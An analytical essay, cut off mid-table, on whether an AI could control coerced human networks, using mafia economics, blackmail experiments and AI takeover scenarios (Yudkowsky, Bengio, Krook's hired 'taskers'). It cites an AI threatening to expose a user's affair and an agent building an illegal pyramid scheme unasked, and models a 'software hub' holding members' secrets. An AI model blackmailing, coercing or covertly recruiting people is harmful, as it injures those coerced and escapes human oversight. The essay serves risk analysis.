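# Could an AI coordinate coerced human networks? Evidence from how criminal organizations enforce loyalty

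## What the question is and why mafias bear on it

Criminal organizations have to keep people obedient without help from the law. A smuggler cannot sue a courier who disappears with the cargo, and any arrested member can offer to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence. Yet some have lasted more than a century. Mafias, cartels and gangs control their members through a mixture of pay, kinship, shared guilt, surveillance and punishment, and economists, sociologists and courts have recorded in some detail how these methods work and how they fail.

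Those records now bear on the newer problem of whether an AI system could control people who would rather not obey it. AI systems can plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, but they need a person to deliver a parcel or sign a lease. Most such errands are ordinary paid work and raise no special difficulty. Directing a group of unwilling people would be harder, because the system would have to keep them from quitting, stealing or going to the police. *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), the organized crime threat assessment by the EU police agency Europol, warned that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". It gives this warning in one sentence and doesn't explain what would hold such a network together.

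### Four ways to get a person to act

An AI system could pay, persuade, deceive or coerce people. Someone who is paid does the job for the money. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the other three methods by what happens in the target's reasoning. In persuasion, the influencer supplies information, arguments or framings until the target prefers the requested action. In deception, the influencer plants false premises and the target acts on them. Unlike persuasion, deception requires spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. In coercion, the influencer threatens or imposes penalties, and the target complies to avoid them. These definitions were written for AI agents that influence one another, but they draw on older work on people and states and apply to human targets almost unchanged.

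*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines coercion a little differently, as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. By that definition, a gang that takes a recruit's passport has coerced the recruit even if nobody makes a threat. The paper distinguishes coercion from manipulation, which means covertly undermining someone's decision-making, often by exploiting a weakness. Manipulation overlaps with deception but does not require a lie. For example, a recruiter may exploit a lonely teenager's wish to belong without saying anything untrue.

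Real networks mix these ties because each one is weak alone. Paid helpers may take a better offer, deceived ones may find out the truth, and persuaded ones may change their minds. People who obey only from fear need constant watching and look for a way out. Smith and colleagues add that a threat may be more effective when it comes with a justification that lets the target rationalize giving in, and that deception can make escape seem impossible. Recruits might take a job for the money, on a false description of it, and face threats only when they try to leave. A coerced network is therefore a group of people who carry out orders *mainly* because they fear what happens if they refuse, though some pay and some belief will usually be present too.

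### How the idea developed

The idea that an AI might act through people predates the systems that could try it. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligent program that designs proteins, orders the ingredients from laboratories by email, and needs one person to mix them. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 forum post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted the scenario, in which that person is anyone online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". The post asked readers how else an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain control of physical resources, preferably using technology that ordinary scientists expected within fifteen years.

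Several readers were unimpressed. One called the post a request for scary stories and wanted to know first what technology exists, what the AI needs and what its goals are. Another wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI conquers the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. The parody has a fair point, since the power an AI seems to have in such a story can really come from some future technology. A third objection has held up better. When someone suggested that an AI might simply run a very successful company, a commenter asked whether an AI chief executive would control the company at all, or would only be free to do what people expect of a chief executive. It could negotiate a merger, but if it told a group of scientists to start producing nerve gas, they would refuse. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this difficulty because the AI needs its human for only one errand, which requires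 no lasting loyalty, and machines build everything else afterward.

In May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI with no robotic body could still do great damage by manipulating people. A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he argued that the AI need not be superintelligent. One that falls short of humans in some respects could still be catastrophically dangerous if it "can manipulate or pay humans for tasks". He thought organized crime would likely carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that an AI was paying. Bengio offered no evidence for that, but Europol describes something close to the necessary conditions: criminal networks recruit young people online, and these recruits often know little about the wider network they work for.

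In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that fairly simple AI agents can already commit physical crimes through "taskers", people they hire on ordinary labour platforms, once a user has handed over a payment card or login details. Earlier writers, according to Krook, assumed that AI would need advanced robots to commit such crimes. Recruiting accomplices used to be slow and risky, which limited anyone who needed them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that marketplaces built for AI agents to hire people are eroding that limit.

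Krook describes an AI agent that breaks a plan into tasks that are each legal and unremarkable, and gives them to different people, none of whom needs to know that a plan exists. Criminal law has long called such a person an innocent agent, meaning someone unknowingly used to commit a crime. Krook's example is the English case of *Saunders & Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. If software takes the husband's place, no one is obviously responsible, because the law does not treat software as capable of intent and the hired person had none.

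The components exist, and Krook's route from plan to payment to physical act is plausible, but Krook does not document a complete crime carried out this way. The argument also depends on taskers being paid and not knowing what they are part of. A tasker who becomes suspicious can turn down the next job, save the messages and call the police, and nothing in Krook's set-up prevents this. Krook does say that an agent could fall back on persuasion, and cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, but takes coercion no further. Krook therefore explains how software could find people, but it is much less clear whether software could keep them once they understand the work.

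### Misuse, and an AI acting unasked

An AI system might direct a criminal network because a human criminal uses it to do so, or without anyone having asked for a crime. Krook's example of the second case is a user who tells an agent "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has built an illegal pyramid scheme, with a company, regular meetings and hired staff. In both cases the AI is a *software principal*, meaning a system that gives the orders in a network of people, whether for a human user or for a goal of its own.

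Bengio's FAQ makes the same division in a poll for experts. They are asked to suppose that a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI, and to estimate two probabilities. The first (*P*<sub>B</sub>) is that someone will deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic. The second (*P*<sub>C</sub>) is that someone will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself. If the two events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>), or 36% if each has a probability of 20%. Independence is doubtful, though, because weak safeguards would raise both probabilities.

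Some cases look mixed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists outsiders who take over someone else's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. This counts as misuse because a person wants the crime, even though that person doesn't own the agent.

The division affects how far evidence from human gangs applies. A crime boss who uses AI to supervise people or relay messages still has money, violent associates and a name that people fear. The police can also arrest the boss. An AI acting unasked may have no such person behind it, in which case its threats depend entirely on what it can do itself or get others to do. Criminal liability also depends on this division. Krook considers four parties (user, software, developer and hired person) in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the twenty combinations, that of the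 user who set out to commit the crime. Krook proposes changes to the law for the rest. Investigators may find it hard to tell which situation has occurred. Krook points out that if the user is anonymous and the chat logs are missing, nobody can establish whether the agent followed its instructions or departed from them.

### Terms

Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The term "agent" is awkward here because "AI agent" now usually means software that acts with little supervision. In Krook's chain of command, the same program is an agent to its user and a principal to the people it hires.

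| Term | Meaning | Criminal example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | Whoever gives the orders | A boss sends a courier across a border |
| Agent | Whoever carries them out | The courier |
| Defection | Leaving, disobeying, stealing from or informing on the organization | The courier sells part of the load and reports it lost |
| Credible threat | A threat that the target expects to come true after a refusal, and not after compliance | A shopkeeper has seen that a gang burns the shops of those who refuse to pay and leaves the others alone |
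| Hostage | Anything of value to a person that another can harm, such as a relative, money or a secret | The gang knows where the courier's mother lives |
| Compromising information | Evidence of a crime or shameful act that hurts its subject if it comes out | Two members each know that the other took part in a killing |
| Outside option | What a person can expect after leaving, including any protection or leniency from the state | A member considers testifying in return for a new identity |

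For a threat to be credible, the target must also expect to be spared for complying. Otherwise he gains nothing by doing so. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the magazine of Canada's federal police, the criminologist Paolo Campana describes the case of the Sicilian mafioso Tommaso Buscetta. During the mafia war of 1982–84, killers murdered eight of Buscetta's relatives, among them two sons and a brother, none of whom had any role in the mafia. Buscetta later turned state witness, and more of his relatives died. The first murders had left him with fewer people to protect by staying silent.

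*Hostage* also has a wider sense here than in ordinary speech, because nobody has to be locked up. Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, treat both kinship and shared knowledge of violent acts as forms of hostage-taking. People can offer hostages as well as take them. Campana mentions a British ceremony in which a member of parliament stays at Buckingham Palace as a "hostage" until the monarch returns safely from opening Parliament. Anyone can promise good behaviour, so a promise carries little weight until the other side holds something it could harm if the promise is broken. Two criminals who have committed a violent act together have that kind of hold over each other, since either could report the other.

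### Why criminal organizations, and where the comparison is weak

Employers and armies also get people to follow orders, but the law backs them. Criminals, as Campana describes them, have no binding contracts, no state courts and often unreliable information about one another's reputations. Even an oath of membership does little to establish who can be trusted. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent six years inside New York's Bonanno family under a false name. Violence can fill part of the gap, but it draws the police, makes associates nervous and, past a certain level, stops the organization from working. Some groups have built substitutes for the missing institutions. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson, 2022) uses declassified FBI reports to argue that the American Cosa Nostra ran a surprisingly formal court system of its own. A member who settled a quarrel with a gun drew police attention to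 everybody while suffering only part of the harm himself, and the courts gave members a peaceful alternative.

Mafias are relevant because an AI coordinating coerced people would face the same basic problem they do. No court would enforce its orders, and anyone who learned enough to be useful could become an informer. But the comparison is weak in several places, because human bosses have bodies, relatives and reputations.

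Having no body would both help and hinder an AI that tried to coerce people. A witness cannot send software to prison, and Krook doubts that punishing it makes sense, because a user can replace one banned copy with another, and a penalty on the whole model would fall on copies that did nothing wrong. But a promise such as "do this and we will leave you alone" is harder to believe from software. A boss with a family and a home address can offer hostages to back his promise, and software has little of that kind to offer. Software would also depend on human enforcers for any physical punishment, and somebody would have to keep the enforcers loyal too.

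Reputation takes time to build. *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) compares newer groups with five classic mafias: the American and Sicilian Cosa Nostras, the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. All five have existed for at least a century. Because people expect them to survive, the groups can intimidate by threat alone. An AI system that contacts a stranger has no such history to draw on, unless it poses as a group that does.

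Mafias also bind members through initiation rituals, invented kinship and lifelong commitments. In principle, a member may not refuse any order. Reuter and Paoli stress that such commitments work only on candidates who have already absorbed the right values, which keeps the pool of recruits small. Software that hires strangers online could hardly count on finding such candidates. Most organized crime does without these rituals and commitments. The large Colombian and Mexican drug syndicates never built a comparable culture, yet they grew rich and extraordinarily violent, though they proved fragile when governments attacked them. Most illegal trade in developed countries runs through even smaller and shorter-lived enterprises. Anything that software could assemble would probably resemble these enterprises more than Cosa Nostra.

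## Economic theory: when does a threatened person stay loyal?

A courier thinking of leaving a smuggling group compares staying with leaving. Staying brings pay, perhaps some friends, and the risk of prison, while leaving brings whatever life is available elsewhere and the risk that the group takes revenge. Economists have used this comparison to study slavery and forced labour as well as organized crime, and its simplest form can be written in one line of algebra.

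### The loyalty condition

Let *w* be the value to the courier of staying and *o* the outside option. If the courier leaves, the group takes revenge with probability *q*, and the revenge costs the courier *H*. All the values are in the same units, which could be thousands of dollars or any other measure of how much the courier cares. Leaving is then worth *o* − *qH* on average, and the courier stays if *w* is at least that much. Rearranged, the condition is

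*qH* ≥ *o* − *w*

The right-hand side is what the courier would gain by leaving if revenge were impossible, and the expected punishment has to cover that gain. If *w* is 20, *o* is 60 and *H* is 200, the gain from leaving is 40, so *q* must be at least 0.2, a one-in-five chance of revenge. Now suppose the state offers protection and a shorter sentence to members who testify, as Italy's law on informers does, and this raises *o* to 100. The gain from leaving doubles to 80, so *q* must be at least 0.4. If the chance of revenge is still below that, the threat no longer holds the courier, even though the group is as dangerous as before.

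This is a simplified version of a condition in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), where a worker who refuses an employer's terms gets an outside option minus the harm the employer can inflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this harm "guns", which also includes guards and confiscated identity papers. The simplified version splits the harm into how likely it is (*q*) and how bad it is (*H*).

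The likelihood of punishment, *q*, depends on the group noticing that the courier has defected, finding the courier, and getting someone to carry out the punishment. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, *q* is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. That is just enough to keep the courier loyal when *o* is 60, but far below the 0.4 needed when *o* is 100. Perfect surveillance would guarantee that the group notices the defection, but it would raise *q* only to 0.36. So an AI system that constantly watched every member's phone could still lose the courier, unless finding and punishing defectors also became more reliable.

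The condition also assumes that loyal members are safe. If the group harms them with probability *r*, staying is worth only *w* − *rH* and the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*H* ≥ *o* − *w*. With *r* at 0.1, the courier with an outside option of 60 stays only if *q* is at least 0.3, rather than 0.2. The killers who murdered Buscetta's relatives in effect raised *r*.

Leeson and Rogers point out in *Organizing Crime* that a mistaken killing cannot be reversed the way a fine can be refunded. If every member may punish violently, one wrongful killing can start a war inside the group. They argue that this is why members of some criminal groups give up their own right to use violence and leave it to a single boss. This makes mistakes rarer, but the boss can then use the power for private gain, and no court will intervene. Such abuse raises *r*, just as carelessness does.

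### When several people leave at once

So far the courier has left alone. Suppose instead that *n* members leave together, and the group can punish only five of them before it runs out of enforcers or the police step in. If each deserter is equally likely to be among the five, *q* is 5/*n*. In a related footnote, Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe that a threat is credible only if the employer has already invested in the means to carry it out. But their employer faces one worker at a time, so the calculation here is an illustration, not their result.

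With an outside option of 60, the threat works against 25 deserters, because 5/25 is exactly 0.2, but fails against 26. The number of deserters needed to make the threat fail drops quickly as the outside option improves.

| Outside option (*o*) | Gain from leaving (*o* − *w*) | Required *q* | Most people who can leave together and still be worse off for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 40 | 0.2 | 25 |
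| 100 | 80 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 160 | 140 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 220 | 200 | 1.0 | 5 |

In a large group, then, each member's best choice depends on what the others will do. In a group of 100 with *o* at 60, a deserter gains 40 but loses 200 if punished. If everybody expects the others to stay, a lone deserter is certain to be punished, so nobody leaves. If everybody expects the others to leave, the chance of punishment, *q*, is 0.05 with the same enforcers, so the expected punishment is only 10 and everybody leaves. A boss therefore has good reason to keep unhappy members from finding one another. With these numbers, a group of 25 or fewer can't collapse this way.

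The boss can partly overcome this limit by announcing the order in which members would be punished for leaving. The first five will then stay. The next five, expecting them to stay, realize that they would be punished first if they left, so they stay too, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the group. But this works only if each member is confident that everyone earlier in the order will understand this reasoning and act on it. If five members left rashly, punishing them would occupy all the enforcers, and the other 95 could leave freely.

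Compromising information can be used to punish many people at once more easily than violence can. Each beating requires an enforcer who is in the right place and willing to risk arrest, while releasing a secret requires only a message. Software that held files on a hundred people could expose all of them within minutes, so *q* could stay close to 1 however many people left together.

The weak point of such a threat is *H*. Once the group releases a secret, it has no further hold over the person. The harm also depends on how other people react, so someone whose family already knows about an affair has nothing to fear from its exposure. If the secret is evidence of a crime, the state largely decides how much exposure hurts. Suppose that leniency for those who come forward cuts *H* from 200 to 50. If *o* is 60, *q* would then have to be 0.8 to keep the courier loyal. If *o* is 100, the courier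 gains 80 by leaving, which is more than the whole punishment, so even certain exposure would not be enough. Researchers have used a laboratory experiment on mutual blackmail to test whether people who hold damaging information about each other keep their bargains.

### Sharing secrets inside a group

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models how a secretive group decides who should hold information about its members. Members can give one another incriminating evidence, or facts such as their identity and whereabouts. The recipient can use this information to punish the giver, which makes the giver more reliable. But police who catch the recipient will also find the giver. Sharing information therefore makes the group better disciplined but also easier to destroy.

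The working-paper version, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), begins with an example of four members, A, B, C and D. The group gains 1 for each member who has given information to somebody, and giving it to a second person adds nothing. The group loses 2 for each member the police detect. The police detect A and B with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with a higher probability, β, each. When they detect anyone, they also detect everybody whose information that person holds.

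Suppose A gives information to B. The group loses more as a result only when the police detect B and would otherwise have missed A, which happens with probability 1/4 × 3/4. The expected loss is twice that, or 3/8, which is less than the gain of 1. The link is therefore worth having, and so is the link back from B to A. The two then form a pair in which each can punish the other.

C and D can form a pair of their own, at a cost of 2β(1 − β) for each of them. Or they can give their information to A, who then becomes the hub of the group. The police can then reach C by detecting either A or B, because B holds A's information and A holds C's. The chance that they detect at least one of the two is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16, so the cost for each of C and D is 2 × 7/16 × (1 − β). Separate pairs are therefore better as long as β is no more than 7/16. Above that, the hub is better, because the police are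 more likely to get C's information by detecting D than by detecting A or B.

The full model replaces the fixed gain of 1 with a game that the members play over and over. In each round a member can do some costly work that benefits everybody, and would rather leave it to the others. If one of them shirks, the rest can stop working too, and anyone who holds the shirker's information can impose a punishment *k*. If there are *N* members, each contribution is worth λ to every member, and contributing costs *c*, then full cooperation can last when

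δ ≥ (*c* − λ) / (λ(*N* − 1) + *k*)

Here δ is the weight that a member puts on the next round compared with this one. Take four members, λ = 1 and *c* = 3. Without secrets, *k* is zero and cooperation needs δ to be at least 2/3. If shared secrets allow a punishment of 2, δ needs to be only 2/5. So members who expect to work together for a long time don't need blackmail, because the prospect of future benefits is enough to keep them cooperating. Members who care very little about the next round will shirk even under the threat. Sharing secrets helps only when δ falls between the two thresholds. This matters for software that recruits strangers for a single errand, since a stranger who expects no second errand has very little reason to care about the next round.

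The best structure depends on how police investigate. If they follow the crimes, for example by watching drug sales, a boss who never touches the drugs is never detected and can safely hold everyone's secrets. For a case in which only working members can be detected, each with probability 1/4, Baccara and Bar-Isaac value this hierarchy at 3 and pairs at 1/2. The figure of 3 leaves out the loss from the three working members' own arrests. Including it lowers the figure to 1.5, which still favours the hierarchy. Baccara and Bar-Isaac associate this case with mafias. They associate pairs with terrorist cells, because a cell's preparations can be legal and police must therefore watch its members one by one.

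Baccara and Bar-Isaac argue, counterintuitively, that if watching all the members equally would not prevent them from forming pairs, the police may do better to leave one member alone and watch the others more closely. The unwatched member then becomes the hub, who holds the others' secrets. Nobody holds the hub's secrets, so nobody can punish the hub for shirking, and the group works less well than it would in pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac acknowledge that once the secrets are in one place, the police will want to go after the hub, and a group that foresees this will not create one.

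Harsher prison sentences can backfire too. If members punish one another by passing evidence to the police, then *k* is the prison sentence. A longer sentence makes sharing secrets more dangerous, and if it is long enough, members will stop sharing them. Below that length, increasing the sentence only gives everyone who holds a secret a stronger threat.

### A software hub

Baccara and Bar-Isaac's four-person example can be extended to software, which they do not consider. Suppose that the members give their secrets to a program instead of to each other, that the police find the program and read its files with probability *h*, and that losing the program itself does not hurt the group. For a member whom the police would detect with probability β anyway, the group's loss from the link is 2*h*(1 − β), compared with 2β(1 − β) in a pair. The program is therefore the better place for the secret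 whenever *h* is below β.

| Chance of detecting C or D (β) | Cost per link in a pair | Cost with A and B as the hub | Software hub, *h* = 0.1 | Software hub, *h* = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 7/16 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

A program that runs on a server abroad and never appears at a crime scene might well be harder to find than a courier, so *h* could be low. But seizing the program exposes every member at once, a risk that average losses don't show. Suppose that *h* is 0.1 and that the police detect each member with probability 1/4. With four members, the police are more likely to catch everyone if the group is organized in pairs (about 19%) than if it uses a software hub (about 10%). With twenty members in ten pairs, that chance falls to about 0.03%, while with a software hub it stays at about 10%.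 A large group that also cares about surviving might therefore prefer pairs, even though the hub's average losses are lower.

The comparison also understates the hub's risk, because it treats *h* as fixed. Every member is in touch with the program, so every arrest gives the police a phone or an account that might lead to it. Suppose each arrest leads them to the program one time in ten. In a group of four, a member who has escaped arrest would then face a 17% chance of exposure through the hub, which is still lower than the 25% chance in a pair. In a group of twenty, the chance would be 44%, well above the chance in a pair.

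The original example also assumes that detecting one member always exposes the others. An arrested person may say nothing, however, while a seized log still exposes the members it records. If half of arrested members stay silent, exposure through a partner falls by half, and the software hub is better only when *h* is below β/2. Encryption could reduce the hub's disadvantage if the police seized the files but could not read them.

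Members also have to trust the program. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's unwatched hub shirks because nobody can punish it, and the group loses one member's work. A program has no smuggling work to shirk, but nobody can punish it for leaking a secret by mistake, or for demanding more once it has the secret. Such leaks and demands raise *r* in the loyalty condition. The more often the program harms people who obeyed it, the less they lose by defecting.

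### Coerced labour and outside options

The loyalty condition gives the threat a group would need to keep someone, but it doesn't explain whether making such a threat is worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky address this with a model of an employer who can both pay and punish. The employer chooses how much to spend on guns and offers the worker a contract. The worker either runs away or accepts the contract and then decides how hard to work. The employer can't see effort, only whether the job succeeds, which harder work makes more likely. Under the best contract for the employer, the worker gets a wage after success and may be punished after failure.

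In this model, better outside options lead to *less* coercion. Guns save the employer money on wages, because a worker who is more afraid to leave will accept a lower wage for each success. Suppose a certain threat lowers that wage by 10. If the worker succeeds half the time, the threat saves the employer 5 per job on average. If the worker succeeds nine times out of ten, it saves 9. Guns are therefore worth most when the worker puts in a lot of effort and so succeeds often. A good outside option makes that effort more expensive to obtain, so the employer settles for less of it and buys fewer guns. This is consistent with the loyalty condition, because a courier with a better alternative needs a stronger threat to stay but is also less profitable to hold.

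Blattman (2010), in *the economics of child soldiering*, applies a similar idea to rebel armies. Part of the theory, which Blattman developed with Bernd Beber, is that people of high ability know they have good alternatives and run away if a group coerces them. On this view, an organization that relies on force ends up short of capable people, which would be a problem for any coerced network that needs skilled members.

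Escape is worth less to a worker who might be coerced again elsewhere. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who runs away meets another coercive employer with probability γ and otherwise finds free work worth *ũ*. If the average level of guns is *G*, the value of escaping, or outside option, is *ũ* − *G*γ/(1 − γ). If *ũ* is 60 and *G* is 10, the outside option is 50 when half of those who escape meet another coercive employer and 20 when four out of five do. A gang's threats are therefore stronger in a district where other gangs would force the same person to work, even if the gangs never cooperate.

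The finding that better alternatives reduce coercion depends on the employer being unable to observe effort. If the employer could dictate how hard the worker works, guns would save the employer the same amount whatever the worker's outside option, and the amount of coercion would not change either. Acemoglu and Wolitzky regard hidden effort as a realistic feature of forced labour. But software might be good at monitoring, and where monitoring became nearly perfect, a modest improvement in people's alternatives might no longer lead a coercer to ease off, though it would still make the courier harder to keep.

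Most of the history behind this theory comes from places where the law supported the coercer. *Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) starts from the premise that masters had two advantages in using slaves rather than free workers. Slaves could not leave at will, and physical punishment made orders easier to enforce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that employers in the American South relied on local law enforcement and courts for much of their coercion. A criminal group has no such help, so its guns cost more. In their model, a higher cost of guns reduces both coercion and the effort it produces, so illegal coercion should be less productive than the slave plantation was.

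### Work that fear can and cannot motivate

Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, used a related model to argue that threatening pain can be rational, and that the pain falls on people with bad alternatives. Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults. In Chwe's model, the worker's alternatives are fixed and the employer chooses only the mix of pay and pain, whereas Acemoglu and Wolitzky's employer can also make the alternatives worse. Both models still imply that better alternatives protect people from violence.

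How effective threats are depends as much on the task as on the person. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes effort-intensive work, which mainly requires working hard, from care-intensive work, which mainly requires not spoiling anything. Pain suits effort-intensive work because a frightened person can carry more ore, and an overseer can easily see who has stopped. Rewards are more effective for care-intensive work, since fear and anger help less with tasks that need concentration, and a resentful worker can do quiet damage that looks like bad luck.

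Fenoaltea's examples come mostly from antiquity and the New World. At the silver mines of Potosí, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pickmen at the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, many slave miners gained their freedom, which fits the theory because they were recovering precious metal from loose deposits, a job that called for care. Fenoaltea also estimates how much property a slave could ruin. On plantations in the American South, the buildings, animals and other property that slaves could deliberately damage were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements per slave were worth about as much as the slave. A neglected vine might take years to replace, so threats were a poor way to manage the people who tended it.

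Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and information*, reaches a similar result by looking at what the master could observe. Masters had to reward slaves whose work was hard to judge from outside, and the greatest reward was freedom. The evidence from Rome and the Atlantic world fits this, since slaves in such jobs were more likely to be freed.

By this reasoning, threats would serve a software principal best for jobs that are simple and easy to check. Delivering a parcel is such a job, since the parcel either arrives or doesn't. Laboratory work is harder to check. A coerced technician could contaminate a sample and blame the equipment, and the sabotage might go undetected until the product failed. Yudkowsky's imagined AI needed someone to mix proteins correctly, and Fenoaltea would expect payment to work better than threats for that sort of task. In an extension of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's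 model, coerced workers avoid learning skills that make them more useful to their current employer, because usefulness attracts more coercion, and they put too much effort into skills that would help them elsewhere. Over the longer term, training specialists within a coerced network may therefore be hard.

### Limits of the models

These models show the direction of each effect, but they cannot show how likely an AI system is to keep people under control. Whatever the exact values, better alternatives make a person harder to hold, and mass departures strain a limited supply of violence. The courier's 20, 60 and 200 are invented, and different numbers would give different answers. Nobody has measured *q* or *H* for threats that come from software.

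The courier's decision depends on their own estimate of *q*. The real chance of revenge might be 1%, but a terrified recruit may think it is 90% and obey. A program that could not hurt anyone might keep people loyal for as long as they believed it could. People can also underestimate the danger if they refuse to take a threat from a machine seriously. The algebra is the same in both cases, and only evidence about what people believe can show which is more common.

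Historical tests are also difficult. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's theory implies that mafias should have moved from hierarchies towards cells as new technology made it easier for the police to watch individuals. They found little evidence to check this against. Huge trials of connected defendants, like the one Sicilian judges organized in the mid-1980s, did become rarer, but that could reflect either a change in the mafia or a different choice by the judges. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also assume that members settle on whatever arrangement is best for the group as a whole. Real groups grow one recruit at a time, and members cannot unlearn secrets, so a group may be stuck with a structure that made sense when it was smaller.

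People's motives are fixed in the models, but the older mafias use initiation rituals and invented kinship to change them. A member who has come to see betrayal as shameful has a higher *w* than an outsider would guess from the pay. The loyalty condition can include that value but cannot explain where it comes from. Chwe's article, in which whipping is the solution to an optimization problem, also discusses the dangers of rational-choice modelling.

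The biggest gap in these models is whether a boss would carry out a threat after someone refuses. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer has already paid for the guns by then, and in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's, the punisher loses nothing by punishing. A real boss who sends an enforcer after a deserter spends money, risks an arrest and gets nothing back from the deserter. He benefits only if the punishment keeps other members from leaving. If he loses 30 by punishing and gains 5 for each member who stays as a result, punishing makes sense when ten members would otherwise leave but not when two would. Software that threatens one stranger in private has no other members to deter, and a stranger who realized this would have some reason to doubt a threat of violence. There is less reason to doubt a threat to release a secret, because the program can do that with almost no effort, and even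 a tiny benefit or a rigid rule in its instructions might be enough to make it follow through.

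## Laboratory experiments on blackmail, leniency and obedience to machines

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner would then inform on him. A promise of silence is worth little once the prisoner is free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to an act the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. A prisoner with nothing to confess could commit such an act in front of the kidnapper, "to create the bond that will ensure his silence".

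Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, argue that criminals, corrupt politicians and adulterers all cooperate by sharing compromising information. This works even between people who will never deal with each other again, and the police or an angry spouse takes on the burden of punishing. It requires an outside authority that reliably punishes the offence once someone reports it but is unlikely to discover it alone, because a secret that is about to come out anyway gives nobody leverage. The head of Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs, advised customers to choose a partner with as much to lose as they had. Hackers later published the customers' details, often with catastrophic consequences for the people exposed.

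### Blackmail in the venture game

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna, using a game modelled on a robbery. Two players decide separately whether to take part. If either stays out, each gets €4.50. If both take part, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, which gives each player €6.50, or run off with it, which gives the guard €8.50 and costs the other player €1. Selfish players who expect selfish partners should stay out, because taking part would earn them only €3.75 on average.

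The students first played eight rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The experimenters then labelled the 94 students who had chosen to run off at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". The hawk label served as the compromising information. In some groups, players could penalize a partner, but only one they knew was a hawk. The penalty cost the hawk €4 and the punisher €0.50. Each group played nine rounds with all labels visible, then nine in which players chose whether to show theirs.

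If the partner punishes cheating with probability *v*, running off is worth 8.5 − 4*v*, so sharing the loot pays better when *v* is above one half. But punishing costs €0.50 and recovers nothing, so a purely selfish partner would never punish. A boss deciding whether to pursue a deserter has the same problem.

The threat still increased cooperation. Without the penalty, hawks who recognized each other mostly cheated. When the penalty was available and all labels were visible, they cooperated significantly more, though still less than pairs of doves. When showing the label was voluntary, hawks who both showed it cooperated about as much as doves did. Group solidarity cannot explain this, because hawks who recognized each other showed none without the penalty.

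But most hawks hid their label, and they showed it less often when a penalty was possible than when it wasn't. Hiding it gained them little, since other players assumed that anyone without a visible label was a hawk. The few who did show it may have been unusually cooperative or quick to understand the game, and they had already had nine rounds of practice. The rounds with visible labels are therefore a better guide to how shared secrets affect people in general.

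A software principal would usually have a one-sided hold over its recruits, because nobody can send software to prison. In the experiment, a hawk who met a dove was in a position like the recruit's, since only the dove could punish, and most of these hawks stayed out. Gambetta and Przepiorka suggest that some doves might punish a hawk out of resentment even after fair treatment. A hawk who shares with such a dove ends up with €2.50, less than the €4.50 for staying out. Recruits might similarly avoid giving software a secret if they suspect that it would use it against them whatever they did. They would have some hold of their own if they could expose the system to a company able to shut it down.

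Gambetta and Przepiorka also point out that a secret is harder to return than a hostage, because nobody can be sure that no copy of the evidence remains. They did not test Schelling's own case, in which someone commits a crime to have a secret to share. Wiretaps do offer some evidence on how shared violence binds mafia members.

### Camorra members, ordinary criminals and students

Students may be a poor guide to how criminals behave. *Cooperation, Punishment and Organized Crime* (Nese, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments with 129 imprisoned members of the Camorra (the mafia-type organization of the Naples area), 109 ordinary prisoners and 109 students from the same region. Each player received 10 tokens, worth €3, and could keep them or send them to an anonymous partner from the same group. The experimenters tripled any tokens sent. If both players sent their tokens, each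 ended with 30, and if both kept them, each ended with 10. If only one sent them, the sender ended with nothing and the other player with 40.

In a second version, a third person from the same group could spend their own tokens to punish either player, and each point of punishment took three tokens from the target.

| | Camorra members | Ordinary criminals | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players who cooperated when nobody could punish | 86.7% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
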